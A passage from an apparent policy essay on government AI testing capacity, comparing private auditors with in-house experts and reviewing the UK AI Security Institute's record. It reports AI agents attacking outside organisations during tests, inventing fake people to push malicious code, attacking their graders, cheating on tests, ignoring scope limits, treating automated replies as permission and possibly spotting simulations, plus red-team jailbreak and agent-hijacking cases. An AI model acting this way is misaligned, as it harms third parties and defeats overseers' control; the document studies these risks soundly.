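Arguments like this can seem to justify any project, because even a claimed one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity is worth a great deal if the future is valuable enough. Counting only living people limits the problem. Britain's stake is then £138 trillion, and a one-in-a-billion chance of saving it is worth £138,000. Winter and Bullock distrust the idea that extinction is an infinite cost which outweighs everything else. They reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its benefits could be just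 as infinite. They should have been equally suspicious of "almost unlimited" spending.

Even if the danger is large, an institute may need to reduce it only slightly to justify its cost. Britain's would cost £660 million over ten years and, to be worth that, would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 210,000. If the risk over that decade were 1 per cent, the institute would need to remove about one two-thousandth of it. Finding and fixing real weaknesses in widely used models could plausibly achieve that. Officials could reasonably limit funding to work whose supporters can explain how it lowers the risk and produce evidence for the early steps, such as faults that testers found and developers repaired.

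The money could instead go to health care. The Treasury values a year of life in full health at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). A £66 million health programme would match its cost by providing about 940 such years, and doctors could check whether it had. Some preventive spending also draws on past evidence. iRAP's *England's Safer Roads Fund forecast to deliver £1.25bn in injury prevention benefits* describes a scheme that rates roads by their design so that councils can improve them before a serious crash. The case for preparing for AI is similar, except that road engineers know from thousands of past crashes which designs kill people.

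Britain can afford both the roads and £66 million for work on AI risk, and governments already fund things whose benefits are hard to measure, such as armies. A cautious finance minister could still reasonably prefer the roads, and the case for that is much stronger at Jones's scale, where 1 per cent of British output would be about £30 billion a year. Hiring raises a similar objection, because a researcher who joins the government may leave a company's safety team, and the world then gains less than the full value of her work.

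Government agencies are hard to close. Their staff have jobs to protect, and they know more than anyone else about the danger that justifies those jobs. If an institute costing £66 million a year ran for thirty years, the total in today's money would be about £1.2 billion instead of £500 million, and it would need a 2.4 per cent chance of saving £50 billion to break even. Winter and Bullock acknowledge a related worry, that regulators with new tools will look for excuses to use them. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that gathering information and hiring experts are powers that are hard to abuse. They don't explain why agencies should be easier to undo than the laws they describe as sticky.

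So far, the American centre's history suggests that an agency's purpose can change faster than its size. Within three years after it was founded as a safety institute, its job had come to include resisting foreign regulation. If a law ended an agency's funding after five years unless parliament renewed it, parliament would regularly have to decide whether the original reason for the agency still held.

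The last worry is that preparation may be far too little. If dangerous systems are two years away, an institute that takes four years to mature will not be ready when they arrive. Winter and Bullock agree that if transformative AI were imminent and serious risks to public safety were appearing, preparation would not be enough and real regulation might be necessary. Some people would argue that this point came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked a company outside their test. They might also suspect that founding an institute lets ministers feel they have dealt with the problem.

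Winter and Bullock's best reply is that stricter measures need the same people, because nobody can enforce a licensing law or verify a treaty without knowing how to test a model. Campaigners for a ban should therefore want government expertise too, while continuing to argue for the ban. But this reply doesn't address a danger that comes early, when wider emergency powers might be the only ones that work fast enough. Winter and Bullock leave those powers out of their proposals because governments could abuse them.

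### What sceptics of existential risk would still pay for

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the probabilities behind all these calculations. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argued that a forecaster needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, as astronomers have for asteroids. AI extinction has neither, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement. If they are right, no official should put 1 per cent into a formula and act on the result. This applies to Jones's model even if its apparent mistake is corrected.

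Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. Such inventions take decades to change an economy because firms and public services have to reorganise around them, which gives society time to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep powerful models in a few trusted hands. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm, whoever causes it. But they also recommend more technical expertise in government, public funding for research on AI's risks, and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems.

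So these sceptics would keep much of what an institute does. Tracking incidents is useful even if AI is an ordinary technology. Testing models for hacking ability is useful if the results help hospitals and power companies fix their software. An institute with a budget of £66 million a year would cover its costs by preventing one £2 billion cyberattack every thirty years, even if it did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Sceptics would presumably spend less on loss-of-control research, but perhaps still fund some, since agents that break out of tests are already a practical nuisance. They would resist licensing, especially any scheme that reserved the best models for a handful of approved companies.

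### Five tests for a policy that nobody should regret

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tried in August 2026 to find measures that would be sensible on either view. Its subject was the automation of AI research by AI, which could speed up progress with little warning. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, wrote that they were not certain whether the benefits of slowing or redirecting frontier development outweighed the drawbacks. They also feared that a public backlash against AI would produce badly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. They therefore proposed that any policy should:

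- target only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers never materialise;
- avoid putting the more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

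The third test is the biggest difference from radical optionality. Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI may be coming and conclude that money hardly matters. Fist and colleagues ask what the public will have gained from the spending if it doesn't come, which is a better question to put to a sceptical parliament. The two proposals are otherwise similar, since both include more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and better-informed officials.

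A unit that follows developments passes all five tests easily. So does a small team that tests models for dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking, because criminals can misuse today's models. Britain does less well on the fourth test, because when testing is voluntary, a developer that submits its model accepts the delay and the risk of an embarrassing result, while a careless rival avoids both. A law requiring every developer to submit its models would remove that disadvantage, but it would need a body with the power to enforce it, and the fifth test would then apply to that body.

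A national model built to rival the leading companies would have trouble passing the third test. It would cost far more than £66 million a year, and if the danger never appeared, the country would own a system that was probably worse than the ones it could rent. The country could at least put spare computers and experienced engineers to other uses.

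## Could governments rely on independent auditors instead of their own experts?

A government that wants AI checked but doesn't want a large regulator can set the goals and leave the checking to independent auditors. These are private bodies that examine a developer's models or safety practices for a fee or under a licence. The White House Accord and several new American laws rely on such auditors. The idea appeals to people who disagree about much else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies, and its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns that AI could cause human extinction, and Dean Ball, who favours light regulation.

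### Regulators that compete for customers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-wrote the 2021 proposal for government monitoring, worked out a full version of the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A "regulatory market" would work roughly like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fatal accidents for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or charities.
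3. Each developer buys the services of one of them.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed rules and invents the tools for checking them.
5. The government watches the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Private regulators would compete for developers' business, but developers have little reason to pay extra for strictness, so the government has to set the level of public protection itself. That is manageable for self-driving cars, because officials can count accidents. But they could not tell a regulator that let the risk of extinction double from one that halved it until it was too late to act.

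In the revised version of *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark accept that their regulatory model will not work in all circumstances, but they still want governments to adopt it quickly. They also note that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had long preferred to leave AI regulation to industry, endorsed a market in AI testing companies in 2024.

### What the new laws require

Illinois has the strictest state law on AI safety, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that it goes further than the laws of California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The audits start in 2028.

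The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to be independent of the companies they audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can insist that the auditor's staff read the material on site and take no notes.

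But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it. The developer chooses the danger thresholds in that framework, so one with weak rules could pass by following them. The developer also removes trade secrets and other sensitive material from the copy of the report that the state receives. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalty for a repeated violation is at most $3 million, or 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest developer covered.

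California's governor signed two auditing laws on 9 September. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first, under which a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise. The agency must set procedures for revoking a designation, for example over conflicts of interest or misleading reports. Developers don't have to hire one of these organizations, but they have an incentive to, because a court can count an audit as evidence, though not as proof, if someone sues them over harm from their AI.

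From 2029, the second law, AB 1405, bars anyone who has not registered from selling audits needed for compliance with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows how legislators loosened the bill before passing it. An early version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company a month later still has a reason to be lenient.

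The draft Great American AI Act, which members of Congress circulated in June 2026, comes closest to a regulatory market. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, would license the auditors. It could revoke a licence if an auditor lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Auditors would judge whether a developer's framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which makes this audit much more useful than the one in Illinois. They would report to CAISI. A developer that broke the transparency rules could be fined up to $1 million a day.

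Under the draft, nobody could sue an auditor for losses caused by a model it had audited. This would make it easier to find firms willing to do the work, because no auditor could pay for a disaster, but it would also remove a reason to be careful. The draft also faces political trouble because it would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative congressman, called federal pre-emption a "non-starter".

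### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have offered more access than any of these laws requires. In September, Anthropic's chief executive promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would host a permanent team of outside evaluators with access similar to its employees'. He gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example of a suitable evaluator. The team would verify that Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help examine how models are trained as well as the finished products. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

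In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed that legislation cover them along with testing and auditing. Until such a law exists, a company that dislikes what the evaluators find can ask them to leave.

Amodei's precedent was the banking industry, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. It is a good precedent, but those supervisors work for the state, and a large American bank can neither choose nor dismiss the officials who examine it. Even state supervisors do not always succeed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors.

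| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who can remove the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Developer, from those with a licence | Developer | Developer, by switching; government, by withdrawing the licence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer, at the next yearly hiring |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants or needs an audit | Usually the developer | Developer; state, by ending the designation or registration |
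| Draft Great American AI Act | Developer, from those with a licence | Developer | Developer, by switching; government, by revoking the licence |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Left to each arrangement | Developer |

In every row, the developer chooses its own examiner. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows why this matters, through an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that hired private firms to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of the plants broke the limit for soot and dust, when 59 per cent did. The researchers then assigned auditors at random to about half of the factories, paid these auditors from a central pool and had somebody else repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the factories responded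 by polluting less.

The auditors under the new system were still private firms, so the problem lay largely in who hired and paid them. Lawmakers could copy the remedy by letting the state assign auditors to AI developers and charge the developers a fee. Repeating a sample of the auditors' work is harder, because the government needs someone who can run the same tests.

### When contracting out lowers quality

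Suppose the government hired the auditors itself. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, explain when it should do that and when it should employ its own staff. They start from the fact that no contract can describe everything the government wants. This leaves whoever does the work free to put effort into cutting costs, which may damage quality, and into finding ways to improve quality.

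A private contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it pursues savings regardless of the damage they do. If it thinks of an improvement, it has to negotiate a higher price, and in the model it gets half of the improvement's value. A public employee needs the government's permission for either change. The government would refuse a saving that did more harm than good. But it could also carry out much of the employee's idea without her, so she gets a smaller share of the value than the contractor would and tries less hard.

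An invented example shows both effects. A government pays for tests of AI models. The testers could stop spending time on odd behaviour that no checklist mentions, which would save £2 million but cost the public £5 million in expected harm. They could also develop a better test, which would cost £1 million in effort and be worth £4 million to the public.

- Contractor: makes the cut and keeps £2 million, leaving society £3 million worse off. It also develops the test, because its half share of £2 million exceeds the £1 million of effort, and society gains £3 million.
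- Public employee: cannot make the cut. If the government could get 60 per cent of the test's value without her, she would bargain over the other £1.6 million and receive £0.8 million. That is less than her effort costs, so she does not develop the test.

The two arrangements are equally good here. If the cut did £8 million of damage instead of £5 million, the public laboratory would be better by £3 million. If officials could forbid the cut in the contract, the contractor would be better by £3 million. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny concluded that private provision is better for services such as rubbish collection, where a town can easily tell whether the bins are empty. They thought the case for public provision was strong in foreign policy and the armed forces, and fairly strong in prisons, where a contractor can save money by hiring cheaper, less skilled guards.

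Some AI testing is like rubbish collection, in that a government can specify the work in a contract and check that it was done. For example, it can require a contractor to ask a model a thousand questions about nerve agents and have two chemists grade the answers, then repeat fifty of the questions to check that the work was honest. Checks on a company's computer security are also fairly easy to specify. Private firms should do these tasks well, and competition should make them cheaper.

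The theory most favours in-house staff when the work is looking for dangers that nobody has yet described. Amodei wrote that during the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to break into the system that was grading them. A contract signed in June is very unlikely to have listed this behaviour, so a testing firm could have met every term and still missed the signs. It could also have saved money by not paying clever people to spend weeks on a strange result. This kind of search matters most for existential risk, because the dangers that worry people most have never happened.

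Using public employees also has a disadvantage, because the same work depends on new ideas, which contractors are more likely to produce under the model. Governments could reduce this disadvantage by hiring researchers who care about the problem and letting them publish under their own names, so that they get credit for their discoveries even without extra pay. They can also fund outside researchers through grants, which do not require anyone to specify the result beforehand.

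The theory also assumes that the buyer wants good work. Under the American audit laws, the buyer is the developer, and a test that finds a serious fault may delay its next product. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), written by the law firm Cooley for such companies, warns that an audit report can become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in a lawsuit. It also lists reasons to want a rigorous audit, including the confidence of customers and investors. A developer could weigh those reasons either way, but it has less reason than a government to pay an auditor to find serious faults.

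### Boeing's inspectors and the crash tests

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers do part of its certification work. Some of Boeing's employees act as the agency's representatives and check their own employer's designs. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know about the change.

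*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had needed more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees in this role who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

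Only some of this is evidence against private auditing. Boeing's checkers were Boeing employees, which the Illinois law would forbid. Delegation also has a better record than the two crashes suggest. No passenger on an American airline died in an accident between February 2009 and April 2018, and the FAA was delegating work to manufacturers throughout that period.

The comparison holds better for the FAA itself. The agency left so much of the work to Boeing that its own engineers did not know which questions to ask. The same could happen to a government with honest auditors if nobody in the government understood their reports. After the crashes, the FAA still had people who could step in, and in November 2019 it took back the job of certifying each new MAX as fit to fly. A government without its own experts would have had nobody to give that job to, and after a loss of control over AI there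 might be no time to take it back.

The government's car crash tests are a more encouraging example. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration started rating new cars in the late 1970s by driving them into a barrier at 35 miles an hour. It buys the cars from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer cannot send it a specially strengthened one. Private laboratories do much of the testing under contract, but the agency picks the car, writes the test procedure and pays for the work. Such a contract should work well on Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's account, because the agency can specify the speed, the barrier and the dummies.

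A private body has also found weaknesses in cars that the government's tests missed. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began running crash tests in which only a front corner of the car took the impact. Of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models tested, only three earned a rating of good or acceptable. Insurers pay when drivers are hurt, so they want a tester that finds faults. AI has no equivalent for its worst risks, because no insurer could cover them.

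Cars are easier to test than AI models in two other ways. An official can buy a car, but cannot buy a model that its developer has not released. A car also crashes the same way whether or not it is being tested, whereas an AI model may detect a test and behave better than usual. Evaluators based at the developer could help with both problems, because they can see unreleased models and watch how those models behave in ordinary work.

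### How auditors and officials could share the work

Supporters of private auditors argue first that auditors are faster than regulators. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan calls them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) and expects them to use the same technologies as the developers. Anthropic had the embedded evaluators at work within about two months, which is some evidence for this. The laws are much slower, since Illinois will not require an audit until 2028 and California's registry is due in 2029. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, before either date, a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet.

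Private auditors can pay more than most governments do, which helps them recruit. But AI companies can usually pay even more, so auditors may lose their best people to the developers they audit.

The best argument for private auditors is that there can be several of them. A single government laboratory may have a blind spot, or a minister may tell it to stop studying something. When the American testing centre's purpose changed, a non-profit such as METR could have continued studying loss of control regardless of the commerce secretary's views. But having several auditors helps only if somebody compares their findings. If each developer hires only the most convenient auditor, the public gets one opinion per company. A licensing scheme also brings back the risk of political interference, because the centre that issues the licences could refuse one to an auditor whose findings it disliked.

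These arguments support using private auditors, but not relying on them alone. Somebody has to decide which auditors are competent. Under the draft federal act, that means judging whether their methods have become obsolete, which takes people who know the current ones. The draft's sponsors seem to have recognised this. Their bill is the most ambitious American plan for private auditing, but it would also authorise $100 million a year for the government's own testing centre, up from $15 million now, and let the centre pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. Roll Call notes that the draft would end the centre's legal authority after three years, which might deter some of the experts it needs.

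A government could spend less by only keeping a list of auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the state's registry at $5 million to $10 million a year. That would pay for checking auditors' paperwork and investigating complaints, but probably not for a team that could tell whether an auditor had missed something.

Private firms could sensibly run the repeatable tests, which are also the most numerous. The state would assign the firms, collect the fees from developers and read the reports before the developers removed anything. Its own staff would repeat a sample of the tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and spend the rest of their time looking for dangers that nobody has identified yet. Embedded evaluators could help with that search if a law protected them from dismissal and required them to report to officials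 as well as to their hosts. The state's team could be much smaller than one that tested every model itself, but it would still need some of the best testers in the country, because its job would be to find what the auditors had missed.

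## What has the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute achieved?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already searches frontier models for dangers that nobody has described yet, which is the job private auditors are least suited to do. It is also one of the largest and best-funded government bodies of its kind, so if public testing is worth paying for, its record should show it.

### Money, staff and legal position

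AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In May 2024 it had just over 30 technical staff. Two years later it had roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and The New York Times reported that it had £360 million in government funding.

AISI costs about £66 million a year to run, which is high by international standards. The American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, reports that the autumn 2026 Budget gave AISI another £120 million but does not say how many years the money covers. If it came on top of existing funding, the annual budget would rise by about 60 per cent over a three-year period,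 or 30 per cent over six years.

AISI still has no regulatory power. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister for AI described its role as building evidence about risks to inform government decisions (Narayan, 2026). Parliament has had some trouble getting that evidence. In September 2026, a committee of MPs complained in a letter on UK Parliament's website that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting.

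### From access to repair

A test before release goes roughly like this:

1. The developer agrees to share the model. It can also refuse, and in September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. AISI's researchers do not learn how the developer trained the model.
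2. AISI measures what the model can do. Its staff switch off some of the developer's filters, because otherwise they could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. They may ask the model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically, or let it loose on a simulated computer network.
3. A "red team", whose members play the part of attackers, tries to get past the safeguards that ordinary users would face. In spring 2026 AISI's red team needed about six hours to make the newest version of ChatGPT give hacking tips.
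4. Staff read the records of what the model did, since scores can mislead. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability.
5. AISI sends the faults to the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back.
6. AISI publishes some of the results. It keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies.

In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI credited the two governments' testers with improving its products. It cited joint testing of its safeguards against biological misuse and quick repair of the weaknesses that testers found.

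One of its examples, from the American centre, shows why persistence matters. The testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought neither was useful to an attacker. They kept working and found they could combine the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. A contractor working through a checklist would probably have recorded the two flaws as harmless and not investigated further.

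These claims come from OpenAI, which had reason to sound cooperative. Outsiders also cannot tell how many faults AISI has reported or how many the developers fixed, because so much of the work is private. This makes it hard to judge what may be AISI's most useful work.

### What the tests have found

In December 2025 AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The table gives some of the changes that DSIT highlighted in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

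| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks completed | Under 9% in 2023 | About 50% |
| Hour-long software tasks completed | Under 5% in 2023 | Over 40% |
| Hacking tasks that need up to ten years' experience | None completed | First one completed |
| Time AISI needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules | Minutes, for an earlier generation of models | Several hours |

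The last row is good news, since breaking the safeguards had come to take about 40 times as long. But AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Needing several hours of expert work will deter a casual criminal but is little obstacle to a hostile state. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method of breaking into the best-defended systems, so the time needed may fall again if attackers build something similar.

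AISI also measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can finish alone, based on how long a human expert would need. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that this length was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Tasks become almost three times as long in a year if their length doubles every eight months, and more than five times as long if it doubles every five. However, AISI calls its set of tasks narrow and has found that the apparent speed of progress depends partly on how much computing the testers let each model use.

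Longer exercises come closer to a real attack. One, The Last Ones, simulates a small and weakly defended company network. An attacker must complete 32 steps, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so soon after. Tech Jacks Solutions gave success rates for Mythos of 3 in 10 in April and 6 in 10 later, and for GPT-5.5 of 3 in 10, but could not confirm these figures.

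AISI then spent five months building a much harder exercise, Zero Energy, with help from an American security company. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December AISI announced that two had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

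Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats from AISI's report that make the result less alarming. No human defenders were watching the network, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up let the models start further inside the network than intended. AISI's forecast was therefore about a harder test than the one the models solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still made no progress, so the improvement from one model to the next is probably real.

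Such abilities soon spread beyond the leading companies. In July 2026 AISI found that the best models with published weights, including China's GLM-5.2, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore have about half a year to prepare before that ability is available to everyone, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

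AISI has also studied persuasion, which bears on the risk that a small group could use AI to gain power. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, its researchers and their colleagues had 19 models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models could change people's opinions, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

AISI also funds research that might reduce the danger from AI, which testing only measures. Its Alignment Project pays for work on making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend. In February 2026 the project announced its first 60 grants, and AISI said that contributions from new partners had brought the total fund to £27 million, an average of at most £450,000 per grant. It is too early to say whether any of the funded projects will succeed, but they are the part of AISI's spending aimed most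 directly at loss of control, and grantees can continue even if a developer stops sharing its models.

### The tests that reached the live internet

In July 2026 AISI's testing put outsiders at risk. Its staff had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for accepting it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

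AISI had deliberately given the agents open access to the internet and disabled the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody was watching the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it only on 28 July, when a general alarm picked up unusual traffic. Stopping everything then took about an hour. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered this soon enough as models improved.

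AISI has since required staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent while it runs. It did not allow internet access for Zero Energy. Eastern Eye reports that AISI also suspended further tests of Mythos and informed the data protection regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's authority on computer security.

Public testing adds a risk, because ordinary customers do not get models with the filters off, and every government that opens a laboratory like AISI's creates another place from which such a model could do damage. Ten badly secured national laboratories might be worse than one good one. But leaving the tests to developers would not have removed the danger, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month during a test that the company ran itself.

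Out-Law notes that some commentators suspected that incidents like this one were publicity stunts meant to show how powerful the developers' products were. AISI's account is harder to dismiss because AISI sells no product.

AISI also drew on such incidents to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra could go outside its assigned task and attack software that other people's programs depend on, so that the victims would install the malicious code themselves. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to list exactly what it was allowed to touch.

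GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI had again switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, and the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Even so, AISI obtained evidence about loss of control before the public could use the model.

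### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had the letter published the next day. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warned that AI systems might soon build their successors without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". Though "highly uncertain", they believed AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

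According to the reasoning described in Inc. Russia (2026), AI research could speed up substantially as early as 2027, and the danger does not depend on full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. Any mistakes those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models.

The directors supported this with figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, did most of the work in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Neither figure measures how much faster the companies are making progress, because agents can do a lot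 of work on experiments that produce no useful results.

The directors acknowledged these weaknesses, including that much of the data came from the developers' own assessments. They also named several things that could slow progress, such as shortages of computing power and training data. AI systems also struggle to interpret ambiguous results. AISI's most important warning therefore relies heavily on data it did not collect, which complicates the case for public capacity. AISI can measure a model's hacking ability in its own laboratory, but it cannot observe there how a company uses its models to do research. Companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, and they may never release some of them. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the letter also said that signs of self-improvement might become available only after the process has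 begun.

AISI promised to publish draft voluntary industry standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research and risk management. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set a deadline of the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Such standards could help outsiders compare developers, who currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable. Openness about automated research would also give AISI better evidence than it had for the letter, if developers complied.

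### What would have happened without AISI?

Developers have their own red teams and can hire private testers, so they would probably have found some of the same faults without AISI. Companies also had commercial and legal reasons to make their models harder to misuse, so AISI can take only part of the credit for the 40-fold improvement in safeguards, and nobody can separate its contribution from theirs. However, AISI told The New York Times that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The companies had evidently either missed those gaps or tolerated them.

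Mythos is a better case for judging what AISI adds. When Anthropic withheld the model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its own findings six days after the company's announcement. Without AISI, British ministers would have had to either trust a company that benefits from a reputation for powerful products or wait for the Americans to tell them about the model.

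Ministers used the findings almost at once. On 15 April the technology secretary and the security minister warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. The letter cited AISI's evaluation of Mythos, according to The Record. After the Zero Energy result in December, the NCSC told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It also urged them to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

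None of this proves that AISI has prevented an attack. Much of the NCSC's advice was old, as its deputy technology chief admitted, and some companies will have ignored it. But AISI has given the government reliable information quickly, which is the main thing Whittlestone and Clark hoped for in 2021. The evidence is much stronger for hacking than for existential risk, where AISI's main contributions so far are a warning, some early tests and research grants that have had little time to produce anything.

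### Can a passed test make people less safe?

Critics of testing worry that it can do harm through false reassurance, even when the testers make no mistakes. If a model passes AISI's tests, the developer may advertise the result, ministers may relax and customers may take fewer precautions.

The more often a test catches dangerous models, the more reassuring a pass should be. Suppose the test never fails a harmless model, and officials think a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous.

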